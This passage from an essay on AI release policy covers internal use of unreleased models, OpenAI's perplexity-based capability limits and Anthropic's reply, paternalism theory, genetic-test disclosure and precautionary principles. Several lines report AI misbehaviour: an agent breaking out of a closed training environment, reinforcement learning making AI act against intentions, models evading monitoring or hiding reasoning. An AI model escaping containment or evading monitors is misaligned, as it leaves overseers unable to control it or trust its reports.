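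An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson went further and said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. It said it might slow down or hold back even against its own interests, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Anthropic therefore accepts the critics' main premise, although neither company promised to stop training.

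The sources were anonymous, some worked outside the two companies, and the article does not report how many held each view. The article is good evidence of a serious dispute, but it does not measure staff opinion. If the sources are right that nobody can reliably control these models, internal use is a strange remedy, because it would put the models to work close to the company's own code, its other weights and the training of their successors.

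### Who gains from private use?

A landlord who stores explosives in the basement puts his tenants at risk even if he never sells any. A good lock reduces the risk, but the tenants could still ask what they get in return for bearing the rest. Internal use of a dangerous capability raises the same question of fairness, because the company keeps the capability while outsiders such as Hugging Face bear part of the risk.

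Companies already put private models to valuable use. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Although anyone can use the theorem, only Anthropic can use the model to look for more. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described another private model that Anthropic used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release.

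The gap between private and public models can be large. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese report on figures Anthropic published in December, lists three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

A private lead can also grow, because each model helps build the next. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of this at Anthropic by METR, an outside evaluator. METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If a company kept up the doubled pace for a year while a rival stayed at the old pace, its lead would grow by a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

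Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason for secrecy, and the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead.

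A company could also use a private model to trade on financial markets, search a competitor's software for flaws, or plan a lobbying campaign. These are hypothetical cases, but the incentive to accept too much risk is real. Commey writes a laboratory's payoff as

profit − χ × harm,

where χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory itself bears. Suppose internal use would earn a company $500 million and cause expected harm of $800 million. If the company bore a tenth of the harm, it would count only $80 million and see a gain of $420 million. Other people would bear the remaining $720 million. Legal liability would raise χ, but only if victims could trace the harm to the company and the company could afford to pay.

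Private use can be fair. Drug companies keep new compounds private while they test them, and patients benefit later. But a company that imposes a serious risk on outsiders owes them something in return, such as compensation, a share of the benefits, or some say in the decision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it. These measures would help the public see the risk but would not give them a share in the gains.

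The fairness problem is awkward for anyone who fears concentrated power, because keeping a model for internal use concentrates power more than any form of release, since even vetted outsiders get no access. OpenAI says it does not want a few companies, governments or individuals to hold that power, and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that Altman, its chief executive, repeated the worry in August. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release, and that using it privately would give one company too much power, has a reason to want nobody to build it.

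### Limits on capability itself

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on both released and unreleased models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to build AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the argument that an AI far beyond human understanding might be impossible for humans to control even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning that it shared its makers' aims.

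The proposal lacks much of what a limit would need to work. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

OpenAI did suggest a measure, *perplexity*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* words

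perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another has a perplexity of 4 over the two words, which means it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A laboratory can measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It can therefore apply a limit before the model is trained to do tasks for people.

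Limiting computing power instead could miss leading models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released this year each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the old rate, a laboratory would have taken four and a half years to reach a limit set 0.1 below its best model's log perplexity. At the new rate it would take less than eight months, so negotiators would have little time to agree on the next threshold. OpenAI also took its test text from its own code, whereas a common limit would need text that every laboratory could use and that none had trained on.

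Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks to a limit based on pretraining alone, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out in detail:

- *It misses later progress.* Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, did almost equally well at predicting text, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 and scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
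- *Laboratories could cheat cheaply.* By adjusting how it trains a model, a company could make the prediction score look worse without making the model any weaker.
- *It could make models less safe.* Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

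Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic expects laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods. They might then advance faster when the limit rose.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would catch a model like o3, but a laboratory can take the first two only once it has a model to test. Perplexity gives an earlier but less accurate warning, so a workable system probably needs both kinds of measure.

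Neither plan would settle what to do with a model that finds software flaws. Such a model can be dangerous in an extortionist's hands even if it is well below superintelligence, so a laboratory could build it within the limit and still have to decide whether to release it. A company that stayed within the limit could also keep its private advantage.

### The case for building anyway

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits. He also believes that careful developers can make it safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants developers to slow down instead, and proposes legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

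Defenders also need strong models. Anthropic's partners could not have used Mythos Preview to find flaws in critical software if nobody had built it. Safety researchers need them too, since failures such as hidden reasoning may appear only in more capable models. If researchers studied only weak models, they might design a monitor that works on those but fails on the first strong one.

Safety research and defense are good reasons to have some strong models, but weaker reasons to keep making stronger ones. A laboratory could stay at one level of capability until its researchers understood the models they already had, which is the idea behind OpenAI's thresholds. Defenders need a model as good as Mythos largely because attackers may get one. A laboratory that builds the first such model helps create the danger it then offers to defend against, unless a rival was about to build one anyway.

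Fear of rivals is the hardest objection to answer. Fortune (2026) quotes an AI researcher who says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Rivals can move fast. Within hours of the US Defense Department cutting its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But OpenAI already had a model to offer, and a competitor that still has to invent the capability will take longer. What restraint achieves depends on the length of that delay.

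Every company can make this argument, including the ones that the others fear. If all of them act on it, they may build something that each would have preferred nobody to build. That is a reason for shared limits, and OpenAI makes the same point when it says that cautious laboratories fall behind without common rules. Some restraint is possible even without such rules. OpenAI halted work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a closed training environment, and it says the halt came "at a real competitive cost".

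Amodei thinks a careful company can also improve its rivals by leading them. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front "also accelerates the field". Amodei judges that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but doesn't measure how much safer its rivals have become or how much faster they have moved. A laboratory relying on this argument needs to estimate both, because its example helps only if rivals copy its caution as readily as its capabilities.

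## Is withholding paternalistic?

When a laboratory keeps a capability from the public, some people will complain that it is treating them like children. If they are right, the laboratory cannot defend itself just by showing that the capability endangers its users, since adults are normally free to take risks with their own lives. The complaint fits some restrictions much better than others, and philosophers disagree about what makes an act paternalistic.

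### What counts as paternalism

Much of the modern debate goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill's *harm principle* lets society use power over an adult against his will only to stop him from harming others. Mill wrote that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." He was thinking of legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion, so the principle does not clearly apply to a company that declines to sell something. The principle limits interference rather than defining paternalism, but most later definitions try to describe the kind of interference Mill ruled out.

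Gerald Dworkin gives a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing something, or by omitting to do it, if three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does this without Y's consent.
3. X does this only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, prevent it from diminishing, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

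Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest. Lying to someone meets it, as does withholding information they have a right to have. But it is unclear whether a wife limits her husband's liberty by hiding her own sleeping pills from him when he may be suicidal. It is similarly unclear whether a laboratory limits other people's liberty by withholding its own model.

Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of paternalism by how voluntary the overridden choice is. *Hard paternalism* accepts protecting competent adults from the consequences "even of their fully voluntary choices" as a reason for a criminal law, according to his definition as quoted in Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. *Soft paternalism* protects people only from choices that are not voluntary enough. A choice may fall short because the person was under duress, had the facts wrong, was too upset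 to think clearly, reasoned badly, or hardly considered the matter. The larger and more irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism.

The usual illustration of soft paternalism is Mill's traveller, who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the traveller does not want to fall into the river. A soft paternalist would let him cross if he knew about the danger and still wanted to.

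On two more recent accounts, paternalism is wrong because it involves a demeaning judgement about another person's competence. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* sets out Jonathan Quong's version. A acts paternalistically towards B if A tries to improve B's welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values in a particular decision or situation that B faces, and does so because of a negative judgement about B's ability to manage it well. The judgement must assume that B has the relevant information, so it concerns his reasoning, willpower or control of his emotions. Quong's definition does not require interference, and his example is refusing to lend someone £50 for fear that he will spend it on heroin. Quong thinks such acts are presumptively wrong because they treat an adult as unable to pursue his own good, and so as an inferior. Critics reply that everybody makes mistakes, and that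 expecting a person to make one does not lower his moral status.

Seana Shiffrin's definition is broader still. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, quotes its four conditions, which apply to both acts and omissions:

- A aims to have, or to avoid, an effect on B or on B's "sphere of legitimate agency".
- A substitutes her own judgement or agency for B's.
- The behaviour is directed at B's own interests, or at matters that legitimately lie within B's control.
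- A does it because she regards her judgement or agency on those matters as superior to B's in some respect, or as likely to be.

On this definition, A can act paternalistically toward B without trying to help B. Shiffrin imagines a park ranger who stops a climber from attempting a difficult route because the climber's spouse would be heartbroken if he fell. Shiffrin considers this paternalistic because the ranger, though protecting the spouse, has taken over a decision that belonged to the climber. Begon reports that few philosophers share Shiffrin's intuition about such cases.

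### Five restrictions

These accounts lead to different verdicts on five restrictions that a laboratory might impose:

| What the laboratory withholds, and why | Dworkin | Feinberg | Quong | Shiffrin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking tool, to protect third parties | No | Neither kind | No | No |
| A companion chatbot feature, from adults who might become dependent | Disputed | Hard, if they understand the risk | Yes | Yes |
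| The same feature, from children | Disputed | Soft | Yes, but hardly an insult | No |
| Personal health information that may cause distress | Yes | Hard | Yes | Yes |
| A system for which "the public is not ready" | Only if the aim is to protect users from themselves | Hard or soft, on the same condition | Only if the laboratory also distrusts their competence | Yes, if the laboratory takes over a decision that belongs to the public |

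A laboratory that withholds a hacking tool to protect hospital patients is not acting for the users' own good, so it does not meet Dworkin's third condition for paternalism. The harm principle would allow even a government to restrict the tool. An honest hospital engineer loses something useful, but only because the laboratory cannot tell her from an extortionist. A laboratory might instead turn down small clinics because it expects their engineers to bungle the repairs and put patients at risk. Dworkin and Quong would not call this paternalism, because the laboratory is still protecting patients. Shiffrin arguably would, because running the clinic's computers is the engineers' job and the laboratory has substituted its own judgement for theirs.

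The companion feature is harder to classify. A company might worry that lonely adults would give up their friends for a chatbot that remembers everything they have said and starts conversations by itself, and so withhold it. If the company distrusts its users' willpower, it acts as Quong did with the £50. Dworkin's definition applies only if a company can interfere with people's liberty by keeping its own product from them.

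Groll describes a similar case. Fatima is losing her hearing from loud concerts, and can get to the next one only in Rob's car. Rob hides his keys to protect her hearing. The keys are his, so he violates no property right. Groll argues that he still wrongs her, because a competent person has a right that no one else act solely for her good without authorisation. On this view, owning the chatbot does not excuse the company. But a company that withheld the feature only because it feared lawsuits would not be acting paternalistically, though its conduct might be wrong for other reasons.

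If adults understand the risk and still want the feature, withholding it is hard paternalism. For Feinberg, the prospect of later regret does not change that. Young smokers may know that older smokers wish they had never started, but they still have authority over their own choice. Dependence complicates this, because a user who keeps trying and failing to stop is no longer choosing very freely. A company could let users set their own limits in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Grill (2012) notes in *Paternalism* that the sailors' refusal to untie him is either not paternalism or a special case of it, because he had told them to ignore his later orders.

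Arneson thinks Feinberg's opposition to hard paternalism is too absolute. He considers it fanatical to refuse to interfere when the good at stake for a person is enormous and the interference is slight, as with a law requiring seat belts. A compulsory warning after three hours of conversation might pass this test, even for users who didn't want it. Withholding the whole feature from every adult would be much harder to defend.

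Few people object when a company withholds the same feature from children. Mill thought the burden of proof reverses for a child, so whoever opposes the protection has to justify opposing it. Shiffrin does not count it as paternalism, which she takes to mean treating competent adults like children. The difficulty is the effect on adults. An age check makes them identify themselves for the sake of children, and a ban overrides parents who have thought about the matter and would have allowed the feature. Shiffrin could object on the parents' behalf if the decision was properly theirs.

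Withholding a person's own health results is the clearest case of paternalism, provided she has a right to them. It is difficult to defend as soft paternalism, because hiding a test result from a competent adult makes her later decisions about work, money and treatment less informed and so less voluntary. A soft paternalist could justify only a short delay, to check that she wants to know and is not in the middle of a crisis.

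Whether it is paternalistic to withhold a system because "the public is not ready" depends on what the phrase means. If it means that hospitals have not yet repaired their software, the laboratory is protecting third parties. If it means that people would believe whatever the system told them and harm themselves by acting on it, the laboratory is protecting users from their own choices. If it means that voters would panic and demand foolish laws, the laboratory is not trying to benefit anyone in particular, so withholding would be paternalistic only under Shiffrin's definition, assuming the response was for the voters to decide. A laboratory that uses the phrase should therefore say who would be hurt and by whom.

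### Fairness to innocent users

Restricting many innocent people to stop a few dangerous ones is usually not paternalism, but a laboratory still has to justify it to the people it disadvantages. When Fable 5 diverts a biologist's harmless question to a weaker model, Anthropic is not treating her like a child. But she does lose the stronger model's help so that others are protected from what someone else might do.

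Mill dealt with this problem when he discussed the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, a government could rightly ban it. But people also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction on murderers restricts them too. Mill accepted compulsory warning labels, because no buyer can wish not to know that a substance is poisonous. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, which would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He preferred that sellers keep a register of the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the stated purpose. This would hardly affect honest buyers but would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

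Hosted access with logging works much like Mill's register, and vetted access is closer to the doctor's certificate. His reasoning therefore favours hosted access for everyone wherever records are enough to deter misuse. Records deter a poisoner who lives in the town where he bought the poison, but they do little to deter an extortionist who uses a stolen account from another country and can attack many hospitals before anyone reads the log. Requiring vetting for a hacking tool is defensible mainly because logging alone is unlikely to prevent misuse.

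Whether a restriction is proportionate depends partly on the total burden on honest users and partly on who bears it. Suppose a restriction takes ten minutes a year from each of a million honest users. Together they lose about 167,000 hours, but none of them has much to complain about. If the same total loss fell on 2,000 independent security researchers, each would lose about 83 hours, or two working weeks, and would have a far stronger complaint. A laboratory could answer that complaint by paying for a quick appeals process or by giving the researchers the tool under supervision. If it does neither because the researchers are too few to matter commercially, the restriction is unfair to them even if it prevents more harm than it causes.

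Equal treatment matters too. Airport security searches everyone, so it does not single out any passenger as a suspect. Similarly, a laboratory that asks every applicant for the same evidence does not single anyone out. If it admits large companies on reputation but rejects equally qualified people from small ones, those people can reasonably object that it treats them as suspects.

### Does bad news harm people?

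Paternalists usually predict that people will suffer if they get what they want, and researchers can sometimes test that prediction. One example involves *APOE*, a gene whose ε4 variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. According to O'Reilly (2009), experts had generally agreed that telling people their genetic risk would distress them and bring no medical benefit, because doctors could not prevent the disease and could do little to treat it.

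Green, Roberts, Cupples and colleagues tested the first half of that prediction in a trial called REVEAL, reported in *Disclosure of APOE genotype for risk of Alzheimer's disease* (2009). They recruited 162 adults who had no symptoms but had a parent with the disease, and randomly assigned them to learn their *APOE* result or not. Those who did not learn their result still received a risk estimate based on family history, sex and age, according to *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, a systematic review. The comparison therefore separated the effect of learning the genetic result from the effect of discussing risk.

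The researchers followed the participants for a year and found no significant difference between the groups in anxiety, depression or distress about the test. Among those who learned their result, carriers of ε4 reported more distress about the test than non-carriers. People who had been anxious or depressed beforehand were more likely to have emotional difficulties afterwards.

The trial counts heavily against withholding such results from everyone, but it provides less evidence about vulnerable people. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* points out that the researchers excluded people with clinically significant anxiety or depression, and that most participants were women and well educated. Genetic counsellors explained the results. Green and colleagues, as quoted by MDedge, limited their conclusion to "screened adult children"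 of patients "who request such information".

The trial was also too small to detect rare disasters. If one person in 500 reacted to the news by attempting suicide, a trial of 162 people would have about a 72 per cent chance of including no such case, even if every participant had learned the result.

Later REVEAL trials tested less intensive ways of giving the news. According to *CONNECT4 APOE*, a more recent trial report, a short brochure before the test worked about as well as extensive counselling, as long as a genetic counsellor still took the sample and explained the result. For people without ε4, disclosure by telephone was no worse than disclosure in person, but the trial had too few carriers to show whether it was safe for them. The evidence is also narrow, since 11 of the 14 studies in the systematic review used data from REVEAL and all 14 took place in the United States.

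The other half of the consensus, that the result had no medical use, is now out of date. Doctors can now treat early Alzheimer's disease with drugs that target amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain. ε4 carriers run a higher risk of a side effect that shows up on brain scans, so guidance now recommends the test before treatment, according to *CONNECT4 APOE*. People who withhold information because it is useless should therefore expect to review the decision.

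People also seem to be poor judges of how they would react. In *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk*, a survey of healthy adults, participants who imagined receiving a test result reported worry and sadness, even when the result showed a low risk. The researchers suggest that some participants may have misunderstood the scenarios, and that the survey may therefore have overstated the harm. A laboratory that asked people how a new system would make them feel could overstate the harm in the same way.

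### The dispute over 23andMe

On 22 November 2013, the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its genetic test immediately. Customers mailed in a saliva sample and received health reports without seeing a doctor. In its *Warning Letter* (2013), the FDA noted that the company advertised reports on 254 diseases and conditions. After more than 14 meetings or calls and hundreds of emails, the agency still had no assurance that the company had validated the test for these uses.

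The FDA warned that a woman might have needless preventive surgery if the test wrongly showed a high genetic risk of breast cancer, or ignore a real danger if it wrongly showed a low one. It also warned that patients taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots, might change their own dose after reading a report, and the wrong dose can cause a fatal clot or bleed. Three days later, 23andMe (2013) admitted that it had not met the agency's expectations on timing and communication. Alzforum's *Mail-In Genome Tests* reports that the company suspended the health reports but kept selling raw genetic data and ancestry information to new customers.

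*The FDA is overcautious on consumer genomics* (Green and Farahany, 2014) called the clampdown unwarranted without evidence of harm. Robert Green, who had also led the REVEAL trial, and a colleague had surveyed more than 1,800 customers of 23andMe and another company. Preliminary data suggested that, on average, the customers were briefly less anxious than before. Nita Farahany told Live Science that regulators should wait for "empirical evidence of harm" (*FDA Limit on 23andMe Genetic Tests Called Unwarranted*). Green and Farahany disclosed that Green had written educational material for 23andMe's website without pay, and that the company's scientists had interacted with his research project but had no control over the data or publications.

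On the other side, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, the bioethicist George Annas and the physician Sherman Elias argued that the FDA had required companies only to show that their tests do what they claim.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Customers' calm is good evidence against the fear that genetic news is unbearable, but it doesn't help a regulator judge whether the news is true, since a woman with a false low-risk result may be very calm. Requiring proof of accuracy isn't paternalistic on Quong's definition, because it implies only that she can't check the laboratory's work, not that her reasoning is in doubt. It resembles warning Mill's traveller that the bridge is unsafe.

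The worry about warfarin is different. The FDA feared false results, but it also feared that patients might not adequately understand their results and would manage their own treatment badly. The second fear is a judgement about patients' competence, and Green and Farahany had good reason to ask for evidence of it. The relevant evidence is how many patients changed their doses without advice and what happened to them. A regulator with only the second fear could have required a warning or a conversation with a pharmacist.

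### Mixed motives

The FDA's letter combined both kinds of reasons, as many restrictions do. Dworkin's third condition requires that X act *only* for Y's good, but he asks whether this is too strict, since legislators may pass a rule for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have been enough. Grill describes another approach, which applies the word "paternalistic" to reasons instead of actions. A ban on drunk driving protects drivers from themselves and protects everyone else on the road. Someone who opposes paternalism can support the ban without counting the first reason in its favour.

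The same approach works for a laboratory. Suppose it withholds a hacking tool to protect hospitals, but also says in its announcement that most people lack the maturity for such power. An opponent of paternalism can disregard the remark about maturity and still accept the restriction if the danger to hospitals is enough to justify it.

The laboratory has still insulted people. Shiffrin and Quong help explain why users may resent a rule they would have accepted with a better explanation. The insult can also lie in how staff apply the rule. An engineer who applies for access should have to show that she will not attack anyone or let the tool leak. If the reviewers also ask whether she can cope with learning how insecure her hospital is, they are asking about something that is none of their business. The laboratory should apologize and remove such questions from the form, but an insulting explanation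 is not a reason to give extortionists the tool.

A laboratory can also use a respectable reason to hide a paternalistic one. Outsiders can look for a mismatch between the stated reason and what the laboratory blocks. If a laboratory says its filter protects third parties, but it also stops adults from asking about the risks of their own medicines, the laboratory needs a separate justification for blocking those questions.

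### What evidence can and cannot settle

Researchers could test much of what paternalists predict about companion chatbots. A company could offer the feature to a random half of the adults who ask for it and make the others wait a year. Researchers would then compare the two groups' loneliness, sleep, time spent with friends, and failed attempts to cut down. The study should be large enough to reveal rare but severe harm. Because REVEAL excluded people with clinically significant anxiety or depression, the study should include them and provide proper care. For health information, researchers would also need to record what people did with the results, not only how they felt.

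A trial can't show whether a competent adult is entitled to take a risk, however accurately it measures that risk. Suppose REVEAL had found that one carrier in ten became severely depressed after learning their result. Mill would have had the doctor warn people and let them decide. Arneson would have weighed the depression against the loss of control, and might have withheld the result from some people. Groll would have said that the decision was theirs, even if most of those who chose to know came to regret it.

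## What precaution and irreversibility require

Researchers cannot run a trial to see whether a model will help somebody start an epidemic, so a laboratory often has to decide about release before it knows how dangerous its model is. If it publishes the weights, it cannot undo a mistake. The usual advice to err on the side of caution is hard to follow when people may die whether the laboratory releases the model or withholds it.

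### Weak and strong precaution

Precautionary principles come mainly from environmental policy. Governments had often delayed action against substances such as asbestos because scientists had not proved a link with disease, and by the time the proof came, much of the damage was done. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains what scholars call a *weak* principle. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

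*Strong* precautionary principles require more. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes a statement from the 1998 Wingspread conference of scientists, officials and activists. It calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In a stricter version, governments should prohibit an activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters show that it poses "no appreciable risk".

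Under the weak precautionary principle, a laboratory cannot skip a cheap month of testing on the ground that nobody has proved its model dangerous, but it does not have to keep the weights private. Sunstein, an American law professor, considers this version a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before they will spend anything. He suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. A laboratory could likewise investigate the first sign that its model can design toxins, and withhold the weights if further tests confirm it.

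The strong principle would stop almost every open-weight release of a capable model. Users can retrain published weights in countless ways, and no laboratory could show that all the results would be safe.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein objects that the strong principle gives no guidance, because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Long drug trials protect patients from bad medicines but also deprive them of good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its environmental agency worried that the cost would close local water companies and that people would then dig wells containing even more arsenic. In each case the precaution creates its own risk, and the strong principle requires precautions against that risk too.

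Nobody can prove that it is safe either to publish or to withhold a model that finds software flaws, so the strong precautionary principle, applied to both choices, would also forbid both. If the laboratory publishes the weights, an extortionist may use them to attack a hospital. If it withholds them, the hospital's engineers may miss a flaw that an extortionist finds by other means.

Sunstein attributes the principle's appeal partly to *loss aversion*, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. People also tend to treat the world as safe until somebody interferes with it. Someone who thinks this way will notice the attacks a new model makes possible and overlook those it would have prevented.

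Another law professor, Noah Sachs, defends the strong principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. He argues that it shifts the burden of proof but neither requires the removal of all risk nor ignores trade-offs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds that shifting the burden gives companies a practical reason to investigate whether their products are safe, whereas a company that may sell until somebody proves harm may prefer not to know. This is a good reason to make laboratories test their models, since they know them best. It does not establish how much safety they have to show, or what they should do when withholding fails the same standard.

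### Preparing for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) tried to rescue precaution by limiting it to certain cases. He started from *maximin*, a rule that tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is too timid. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of eight to avoid a possible loss of one. Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, would use it only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

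1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

A laboratory might want to publish the weights of a model that can help design viruses, when it could host the model instead. Nobody knows how likely a terrorist would be to succeed with it, an epidemic would be unacceptable, and experiments might show that the threat is realistic. Whether the laboratory can disregard the lost gains, which is the second condition, depends on what open weights would add. If vaccine researchers can do nearly all their work through hosted access, the laboratory gives up little by keeping the weights private, and under Gardiner's rule it should. If many hospitals could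 use the model only by running it themselves, the lost gains are too large to disregard and the rule does not apply.

Gardiner's rule is less suited to a model that finds software flaws. Withholding the model doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum outcome, because attackers may use other tools to exploit unrepaired software. The rule doesn't apply when one of its conditions fails, so the laboratory should not treat that failure as permission to publish.

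Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Hardly anyone disputes that people should prevent a possible catastrophe when they would give up almost nothing by doing so. Real policy usually involves hard trade-offs, which the easy cases do not show how to handle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also doubts that Gardiner's single rule captures the core of precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better.

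### Proportionate precautions

Steel keeps the weak principle and adds *proportionality*, which has two parts. *Consistency* means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least burdensome precaution that passes this test.

A laboratory might adopt the rule that it must never do anything that could lead to mass death. This rules out publishing the weights of the virus-design model. It also rules out withholding them, because a scientist with the weights could have stopped a deadly epidemic. Since the rule forbids both choices, it fails the consistency test, and the laboratory cannot use it to justify withholding.

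A precautionary rule that requires better evidence may count against publishing a model's weights without also counting against withholding them. Suppose the rule applies only when experiments indicate that a decision would raise the risk of mass death. Tests might show that the model gives amateurs real help with a dangerous virus, while nobody has comparable evidence against keeping the weights private and letting vaccine researchers use a hosted version. Efficiency would then require the laboratory to look for the adequate precaution that restricts users least. If it could reliably remove the dangerous knowledge before publishing, that would restrict users less than hosted access, which would restrict them less than having no model at all.

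Steel also insists that uncertainty must not become an excuse for continually delaying precautions. A laboratory therefore cannot put off its safeguards until it has finished measuring the danger.

A minimum standard of evidence would not solve Sunstein's problem by itself because, as Steel points out, the dangers of the precaution itself may meet the same standard. Some defenders of precaution reply that the duty not to harm people outweighs the duty to help them. Steel rejects this as a defence of regulation, because regulating is an act and can do harm. The reply works better for a company that merely withholds its own model, although a company that publishes a model only supplies the means for others to do harm.

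### The value of keeping a choice open

Precautionary principles often mention irreversible damage without explaining why it deserves special treatment. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave economists a precise explanation, as did Claude Henry in a separate paper.

The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates the value of waiting before an irreversible decision with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows what the farms would earn but not how valuable the forest's genetic resources are. Waiting and then keeping the forest is worth 320 if the genetic resources turn out to be very valuable and 60 if they do not, while waiting and then clearing it is worth 140. Waiting therefore lets the government keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, a choice it loses if it clears the forest immediately.

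*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists call this version "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from related ideas. It requires uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and a chance to learn. It arises even for someone who cares only about the average result and has no special fear of losses.

The same reasoning applies to a laboratory deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the model is safe. Releasing a safe model is worth 100, in units that could be lives, and releasing an unsafe one does harm worth 800. Never releasing the model is worth 0. Delaying a safe release by a year reduces its value to 80, because some people miss the benefits.

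| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 | 10 |
| Wait a year for a perfect test, then publish only if safe | 0.9 × 80 | 72 |
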